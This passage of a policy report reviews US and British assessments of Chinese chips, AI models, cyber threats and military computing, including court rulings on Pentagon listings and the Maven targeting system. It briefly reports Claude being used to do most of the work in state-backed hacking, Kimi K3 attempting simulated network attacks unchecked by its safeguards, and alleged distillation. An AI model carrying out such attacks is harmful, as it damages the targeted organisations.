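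Both companies appealed, and both won in part in August 2026. On 14 August the federal appeals court in Washington found "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out every word of its explanation in the public record, according to the tabloid site RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence* (2026). Friedman had relied on other evidence and on government lawyers' arguments without reading the classified version. The appeals judges held that a court may not supply reasons the Pentagon might not have had.

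The Pentagon may therefore have listed DJI for a reason other than the military usefulness of its drones, which had seemed to settle the case in 2025. But the appeals court rejected DJI's three other main arguments, including that there was too little evidence of state help. DJI stays on the list while Friedman considers the secret explanation. The Pentagon has since listed it again on additional grounds, including alleged links to China's paramilitary police.

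On 18 August the same court ruled that the Pentagon had denied Hesai due process but let the listing stand (Clough, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*, 2026). According to Hesai's summary in Global Times (*Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD's 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026), the judges objected to a listing made without notice, evidence or a chance to respond. The Pentagon now has to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and hear its reply before making a new decision.

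The ruling on Hesai, a sensor company, could also affect other companies. If the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June without showing them its evidence, they can make the same complaint. If that complaint succeeded, companies could correct plain mistakes, such as claims based on a subsidiary they sold years ago or a park where they never had an office. They would still find it hard to answer evidence that the Pentagon keeps secret.

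## Whether assessments predicted technical progress

The Pentagon's listings of companies such as DJI describe what those companies already do, but officials have also made claims about how good China's chips would become, how far its AI models lag behind American ones, and how AI would affect cyber attacks. Several of these claims can now be checked. US officials more than once underestimated Chinese chip factories, though one later estimate looks far too high. Their claims about AI models were more accurate. British officials were probably right about the direction of the cyber threat, but AI models have gained the skills needed for attacks faster than the officials' wording suggested.

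### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires an exact claim, a deadline and a way to check the outcome. The forecast "Huawei will make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025" has the first two, but the outcome is hard to establish because Huawei does not publish its output.

If forecasters also give probabilities, statisticians can calculate a Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

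The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judging a forecaster this way requires many forecasts, because one miss at 80% proves very little. Officials have published few dated probabilities about AI or chips, so a critic mostly has to judge their claims one at a time.

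Export controls make forecasts harder to judge because they can change the outcome. Suppose officials had warned in 2022 that China would make two million AI chips a year by 2025, and had then blocked the machines it needed. If China made 300,000, the warning would look wrong, but it might have come true without the controls. A forecast that China will fall behind can also come true because of the controls rather than any weakness the forecaster saw. The fairest test compares a claim with what happened under the rules the forecaster already knew about. This is possible for most of the claims below because officials made them after October 2022.

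### The general record

Forecasts of military technology have been more accurate than one might expect. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 81 predictions from the 1990s about what would exist by 2020. The predictions came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), though not every scientist rated every prediction. A system counted as existing if someone in a technologically developed country had built and tested it, offered it for sale or put it into use. The average score was 0.76.

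Predictions about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious". An earlier study they cite suggests that computers were easier to forecast because they had long been getting cheaper and more powerful. The sample may also explain part of the difference, because the worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored 0.50 and includes predictions that contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected none on aircraft or vehicles, so one of them had to be wrong.

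The average of 0.76 somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, and they did not count failures to predict technologies that later appeared, which they consider just as serious an error. Some predictions were also easy, such as that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets. A stricter study, which required events to happen fairly close to the predicted year, found that only 14% of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded.

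The study's main limitation for threat assessments is that it counted a prediction as true whichever country built the system. It is good evidence that experts can foresee a technology's military uses, but not that they can foresee which rival will have the technology, or when.

Canadian intelligence analysts have a good record on forecasts about particular countries. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and experts outside their division determined what had happened. The outcome the analysts considered more likely occurred in 94% of cases. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the overall rate at which events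 happened would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were also underconfident, expressing more doubt in their forecasts than their accuracy justified. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes regard underconfidence as a milder fault than overconfidence, but it makes forecasts less useful, because an official may not act on a warning given a 75% probability when it should have been given 90%.

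Mandel and Barnes could score only forecasts with clear wording and clear outcomes. About 16% of their initial forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" and were never assigned a numerical probability, and about a fifth of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. Adding the ambiguous cases back raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the vague ones as 50% forecasts raised it to 0.097, so the exclusions do not explain the good result. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

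These results may not apply to forecasts about China's chips. The Canadians mostly forecast political events up to about a year ahead. Diplomats and journalists could see how those events turned out, but a chip factory's yield (the proportion of its chips that work) is a commercial secret. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, so they do not know how good they are.

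### What officials expected of Chinese chip factories

In October 2022, BIS restricted equipment for making advanced logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Officials did not publish a forecast of what Chinese factories would achieve, but the limit made most sense if those factories would struggle to get much further without American machines. There was already evidence against this assumption. In July 2022 the Canadian company TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, had found a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC in a cryptocurrency-mining machine.

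In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre main processor made by SMIC. In September Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". She was describing the evidence available then, not making a prediction, but Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with SMIC's 7-nanometre chips.

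SMIC had made the chips with an older kind of lithography machine, printing each of the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and ruins more chips than extreme ultraviolet lithography. It is also expensive, but a company with state support and a patriotic customer can afford it. Officials were right that controls would make advanced chips harder to produce, but any who expected a firm ceiling at 14 nanometres were wrong.

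The intelligence agencies did better in March 2024, after the phone had come out, when they expected China to struggle to make cutting-edge chips in volume without extreme ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's newest phone processor with a finer process than before, though it was still less advanced than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. The same month, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It generated the light needed but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The agencies' judgement has held up so far, although they did not say how long they expected the difficulty to last.

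The agencies at first underestimated China's growth in older chips. The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment cited a forecast that China would have 18% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2025, up from 11% in 2019. The industry association SEMI later put Chinese chipmakers' share for 2025 at almost a third. The two figures may cover different factories, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2024 the agencies projected that China would make 40% of all 28-nanometre chips by 2025, and a year later they reported that it had 39.3% of the capacity for older logic chips. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the first is for output of a single type of chip and the second is for capacity to make several types.

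### How many AI chips Huawei could make

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the clearest official estimate of Chinese AI chip production in June 2025, when he told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China.

Outside estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That was roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 that year. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 output of all Ascend chips at about 800,000.

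Part of the disagreement is about what counts as making a chip. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Huawei had used front companies to get more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) from TSMC in Taiwan. The 910C contains two dies, so this stock would have been enough for a million chips if every die worked. Kessler's estimate may have been close if he was counting only chips made entirely in China, but it was probably too low as an estimate of how many chips Huawei could deliver.

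Six months later, in December 2025, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg reported then that officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's figure for 2025 and several times Huawei's own reported plan. The low estimate made export controls look effective and the high one made withholding American chips seem pointless, so each suited the policy of the moment. This does not prove that anyone distorted the estimates, but it is a good reason to ask how officials arrived at them.

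The evidence from late 2026 does not fit the high estimate well. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission still called China's shortfall in computing power "substantial". In December Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory was the main limit on Chinese AI, and that China remained far behind in both. Huawei had relied on foreign memory it had stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and it announced in 2025 that its next generation of chips would use its own memory.

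Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year would have about 5% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A forecast based only on Chinese chip production would have underestimated Chinese AI, because the country's AI developers have other sources of computing power. Analysts estimate that these developers legally bought about a million of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2024. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support a precise claim, but the middle figure is 70% of the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could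 make the following year.

No good public total exists for rented chips, but the effects of the recent crackdown suggest that renting was important. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centres in Asia had spare capacity in November 2026 after the United States tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies. Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips. These reports come from the first weeks of the tighter rules, and companies may find other suppliers.

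Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can save computing power as well. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint notice on 8 September accusing Chinese developers of aggressively using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, forecasts of the quality of Chinese models based on the number of chips in China omitted an important factor.

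### The gap between American and Chinese models

American officials described the gap between American and Chinese AI models very differently in 2025. In June David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a study by his department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind".

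For that study, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It was much smaller on broad tests of knowledge. In a later CAISI comparison, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0 on a broad test of knowledge, against 90.2 for the best American model. The scores were 77.6 and 91.9 on a competition mathematics test, and 40.0 and 73.5 on a hacking test. The description "far behind" therefore fit DeepSeek's hacking ability but not its knowledge.

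CAISI also found in September 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. But CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

#### What "eight months behind" means

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To get this figure, it treated the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions, and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

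chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>)

CAISI then converted the models' abilities into points, with every extra 200 points roughly tripling the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. Finally, it looked for the date when the best American model had been about as good as V4 Pro, and found that this was the release of GPT-5, eight months earlier.

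A gap in months therefore depends on how fast American models improve as well as on how good the Chinese ones are. If American progress speeds up, the same eight months can mean a larger difference in ability. The gap is also usually smallest when a Chinese model comes out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had dropped to ninth by September because American companies had released new models.

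By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results and included tests that were not public. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the mathematics tests, which were public, V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind.

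The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. CAISI's use of private tests is an advantage over public rankings. But CAISI gave cyber ability a fifth of the total weight and estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a partial sample. Someone who cares mainly about scientific reasoning would reasonably see a smaller gap.

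Several other groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published in September 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests only cyber ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

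| Measured by | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026 | about 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 |

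The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the rows are roughly comparable. All of these groups found Chinese models behind American ones, but none found them years behind. Sacks's estimate of three to six months was slightly below the average since 2023, but it was much more accurate than "far behind".

Claims of near-parity usually use a different measure. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure and CAISI's eight-month estimate can both be right, because when all the leading models answer most questions correctly, a small difference in average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks.

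The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China said that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. This was correct. In Stanford's index for 2025, the American lead on a widely used knowledge test shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. But the narrowing was already widely known when the Pentagon's report came out, because DeepSeek's R1 had demonstrated it in January.

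The gap may have widened again in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. If American companies prevent distillation, the gap could grow to an estimated nine months. Readers will be able to check this forecast in mid-2027.

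#### Forecasts based on resources

Qian argues that Americans expect China to catch up partly because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful abilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is little help to an AI company that lacks chips. Stories about Chinese researchers returning home are also misleading. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

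Qian wants to show that the United States could safely slow its AI development, so she has a reason to stress China's weaknesses. Her general point is still useful to forecasters, because electricity, researchers and national plans only indicate what a country might do if nothing else held it back. A shortage of chips has held back Chinese AI.

The measured gap alone is not enough to determine whether export controls worked. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, while the controls became stricter, then looser, then stricter again. Supporters can argue that China would have caught up without the controls, and critics can reply that they failed to increase the American lead. The autumn of 2026 may provide better evidence because Chinese developers lost access to rented chips quite suddenly, but the crackdown on distillation came at almost the same time, which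 makes the two effects hard to separate.

### British forecasts about cyber attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has made some of the most specific official forecasts about AI. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead. According to the NCSC's announcement, the main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. On British intelligence's scale of likelihood, "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

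The NCSC's own incident counts support that forecast on the impact of attacks but not on their volume. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but the total number of incidents it helped with hardly changed, from 430 to 429. However, the NCSC sees only a small fraction of all attacks.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused any of the increase. Intruders got into the retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 by impersonating someone, which criminals were doing long before chatbots. Testing a forecast that AI will increase attacks requires knowing how many would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The forecast is probably right, because criminals use AI to write convincing messages in languages they speak badly, but nobody can confirm it from the incident counts.

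The NCSC also judged in January 2024 that more sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. This proved largely accurate, as the best-documented early cases date from the summer and autumn of 2025, including the extortion operation that Gabbard described to the Senate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The company said the model had done 80–90% of the work and the hackers had succeeded in a small number of cases.

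In May 2025 the NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to improve their existing methods, such as researching victims and developing malicious software. Anthropic's reports that year showed that some attackers were doing so. The NCSC also thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. Anthropic's November case fits that judgement, because the hackers had to make several important decisions in each operation.

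AI models then improved very quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Its tests include a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, the best models were completing it in six or seven of ten attempts.

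By then a Chinese model could sometimes do the same. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. Across 41 tasks in another test, it never took full control of a target, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its developer, Moonshot, had announced that it would release the model's weights, which would let attackers run it on their own computers.

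These tests do not show that the NCSC was wrong about automated attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a deliberate way in, so a model that attacks it successfully might still fail against a well-run bank. The NCSC's term "unlikely" also allowed for a chance of about one in three. But a reader in May 2025 could easily have concluded that automated attacks on whole networks would not be a problem until 2027 or later. Within a year, two models could carry out such an attack against a weakly defended target.

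### Twelve claims and their outcomes

The table leaves out the many official statements too vague to check, so its share of correct claims does not show how accurate official assessments are in general.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories will struggle to get far below 14 nanometres (implied by the US equipment rule) | October 2022 | 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023 and a finer process in 2025 | Underestimated China |
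| China will have 18% of world chipmaking capacity in 2025 | 2023 | Almost a third, by SEMI's estimate | Underestimated China, though the counts may differ |
| No evidence that China can make 7-nanometre chips at scale | September 2023 | Huawei sold phones with such chips by the million | Soon out of date |
| China will struggle to make cutting-edge chips in volume without extreme ultraviolet machines | March 2024 | Advanced chips still scarce in late 2026 | Right so far, but with no deadline |
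| China will make 40% of 28-nanometre chips by 2025 | March 2024 | 39.3% of capacity for older logic chips | About right, on a different measure |
| Huawei can make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | June 2025 | Outside estimates of about 300,000 to 800,000 | Probably underestimated China |
| Huawei can make a few million 910C chips in 2026 | December 2025 | Reported plan for about 600,000; no final count yet | Probably overestimated China |
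| Chinese AI models are three to six months behind | June 2025 | About seven months on average since 2023 | Slightly overestimated China |
| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | September 2025 | Large gap in cyber and software tasks, small gap in knowledge | Too vague to score; overstated for knowledge |
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | January 2024 | More serious incidents in the UK, but no more in total | Probably right; AI's share unknown |
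| Sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations are unlikely before 2025 | January 2024 | Best-documented early cases in the second half of 2025 | Right |
| Fully automated, advanced cyber attacks are unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | Models completed simulated attacks on undefended networks from April 2026 | Still open; progress faster than the wording suggested |

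## Whether assessments predicted military outcomes

A government can correctly forecast a rival's chips and AI models but still misjudge their effect on a war, which also depends on whether the rival's military integrates the technology and whether using it changes the outcome. There is good evidence that civilian computing helps militaries design nuclear weapons and build missiles, but much less that it has decided a war. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not yet used its AI in a war.

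### Supercomputers in weapons design

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented example of a military need for fast computers. Ordinary explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until a chain reaction starts. A kilogram of plutonium, if it fissions completely, releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Small disturbances in the early stages can therefore greatly change the size of the explosion, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023).

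Early nuclear weapon designers could calculate only in one or two dimensions, so they corrected their programs with results from underground tests. Those programs worked for small changes to a tested design, but not for a new design or for a weapon whose materials had aged. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, its scientists needed much more detailed simulations.

Computers also reduce the number of non-nuclear experiments. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb*, the US Energy Department estimated that designing the high-explosive part of a 1955-era weapon took about 180 physical tests, but fewer than five with modern computers.

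China has more to gain from simulation than the United States because it has less test data. It announced only 45 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1996, while the United States carried out more than 1,000. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter in a House select committee's 1999 report on China, estimates how much computing power different weapons programmes need, in MTOPS, the unit of the 1990s export limits:

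| Test data available | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| Some | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| None | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | over 1,000,000 |

The committee placed China in five of the table's nine cells, so its estimate of China's computing needs ranged from 200 to more than a million MTOPS. An official could have used the table to defend almost any export limit.

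The committee judged that China had been using fast computers for nuclear weapons work, but admitted it had little information about how. It wrote that such machines were critical for simulating a warhead in three dimensions without tests, though not necessary for designing one. A complete simulation needed at least a million MTOPS, and the fastest American computers China had bought by then reached about 10,000. The committee added that China would get the full benefit only if it had the right software, test data and production methods.

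The committee's 1999 figure of a million MTOPS is roughly a trillion calculations per second. A single Nvidia H200 chip now does about 34 trillion at the precision that physicists usually need. Weapons scientists still want more computing power. The National Academies found that fully simulating some processes inside a weapon takes more than a billion billion calculations per second, a million times the 1999 figure. More computing power improves the simulations at every level, so there is no obvious place to set a limit based on physics.

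Chinese weapons scientists have also managed with ordinary chips. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on the US Entity List since 1997. The Wall Street Journal found that it had still obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, through resellers in China, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Journal also found at least 34 of the laboratory's papers that mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts identified at least seven as relevant to maintaining nuclear weapons. Some of the laboratory's computers combined Intel server processors with Nvidia gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*. These papers are good evidence that the laboratory has put the technology to use, but they do not show how much its weapons improved.

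#### Phytium and hypersonic missiles

The evidence on missiles is more circumstantial. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that Phytium, a Chinese company that sells server and PC processors, had supplied chips for a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. A PLA major general runs the centre, and former US officials told the newspaper that it works heavily on hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The article, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished, quotes Iain Boyd, an expert at the university. He said that designers have to analyse hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, and that this could take a decade without supercomputers.

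TSMC made Phytium's chips, and American companies supplied the design software. Phytium had signed an agreement that the chips were not for military use. The day after the article appeared, BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese organisations on the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for listing all seven, which is that they supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called supercomputing vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2021).

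The centre's scientists had named Phytium's chips in published papers but had not discussed hypersonic weapons in them. China first flight-tested a hypersonic glide vehicle in January 2014, seven months before Phytium existed and more than two years before the centre unveiled its supercomputer. The computer may have helped to improve the missile after that first test.

The United States had excellent computers and published much of the early research, but China fielded a hypersonic weapon first. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research director, told the Post that the Americans "took our foot off the gas" while China invested. Political priority evidently mattered at least as much as computing power.

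Nobody has used China's hypersonic missiles in a war, so their effect on a battle is unknown. In May 2023, Ukraine used an American Patriot missile to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Moscow had advertised as hypersonic and unstoppable. The comparison is imperfect because the Kinzhal does not glide as China's weapon does.

### Chips in Russian weapons

Wreckage from the war in Ukraine provided evidence that is unavailable from secret laboratories. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a study by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment. It found at least 450 different foreign-made electronic components. American companies appeared to have made 317 of these, or 70%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some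 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

Two American companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western components, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*. Some parts may be counterfeit, but Byrne and colleagues assumed that most were genuine, partly because they had seen assessments in which the Russian government stressed the country's dependence on certain foreign manufacturers. The total of 450 is a count of component types, so it does not show how many of each Russia needed or which it could have replaced.

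Few of these parts were advanced. Many are also found in household goods such as microwave ovens and needed no export licence, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). The Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine in the thousands, uses a Texas Instruments control chip that dates from about 2007. The chip performs about 300 million operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 0.01. The US limit for AI chips is about half a million times higher.

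#### The list of priority goods

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom used such finds to draw up a common list of goods that Russia wants for its weapons. BIS published 38 customs codes in July 2023 and later added seven more. By February 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) had 50:

| Tier | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
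| 1 | 4 | Processors, memory chips, amplifiers |
| 2 | 5 | Radio navigation equipment, capacitors |
| 3.A | 16 | Digital cameras, antennas, transistors |
| 3.B | 9 | Ball bearings, telescopic sights |
| 4.A | 11 | Chipmaking machines, multimeters |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines |

Investigators found goods from all nine codes in the first two tiers in Russian missiles and drones. BIS ranks goods by their role in Russian weapons, by whether Russia can make them, and by how many other countries can. It does not rank them by speed, and the code for processors covers both old and new ones.

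Here officials started with a weapon and examined what was inside, rather than starting with a technology and asking what an army could do with it, as they normally do in a dual-use assessment. This gives much better evidence of military use, but only after the rival has gone to war. The goods are also so common that controlling them is very difficult.

#### A forecast that depended on enforcement

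Byrne and colleagues concluded that the damage to Russia's military capability "could be made permanent" with the right policies. Jack Watling, one of the researchers, told the BBC that Russia could not replace the weapons it had used without the components, according to RUSI's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022). At the time, Russians were taking chips from civilian products such as games consoles, which made their weapons less reliable, according to RUSI's *Microchip empires* (2022).

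Russia replaced its weapons despite sanctions. In September 2023, Western officials told The New York Times that sanctions had slowed Russian missile production for at least six months, but that production had since risen above its pre-war level. The same month, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to examine why controls on American chips "have continued to fail".

One reason was that Russia obtained goods from China. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* describes Chinese companies' shipments of first-tier goods between May 2022 and December 2023. The Department of War says that Chinese state-owned defence firms provided Russia with semiconductors, radars and sensors.

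Watling's forecast was conditional on governments cutting off the supply. They never managed to, so the outcome does not refute the forecast, but it was a poor guide to what would happen because the condition was so hard to meet. The RUSI study was right that Russia's military had absorbed civilian electronics and depended on them, which is usually difficult to prove.

#### Old chips and new chips

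A limit based on TPP would have kept almost none of these components out of Russia, which supports Gupta and Reddie's case against such limits. But wreckage is a biased sample because it contains only the parts carried on the weapon. Examining it would not reveal whether a data centre helped to design a missile or choose its target.

Weapons also contain old chips because engineers choose the parts years before a missile enters service. Today's advanced chips may turn up in weapons wreckage in 2035, and some newer chips already have. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone called the V2U used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same below-threshold computer that Ukrainian forces use.

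### AI in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly but that humans decided what to attack.

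The figure of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how much AI contributed. Planners can prepare a target list long before a war, and the pace of strikes depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available as well as on how fast staff can select targets. Armed forces could also strike quickly before they had such software. In March 2003, American commanders expected to hit several hundred targets in Iraq within a day.

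#### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An unpublished Pentagon investigation counted 123 children killed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 150. The Pentagon figure covers only children, which may explain the difference.

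The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years, and an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, where the site was still listed as a military facility. The Pentagon's investigators also blamed cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians, the short time allowed for checking targets, and officers who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.

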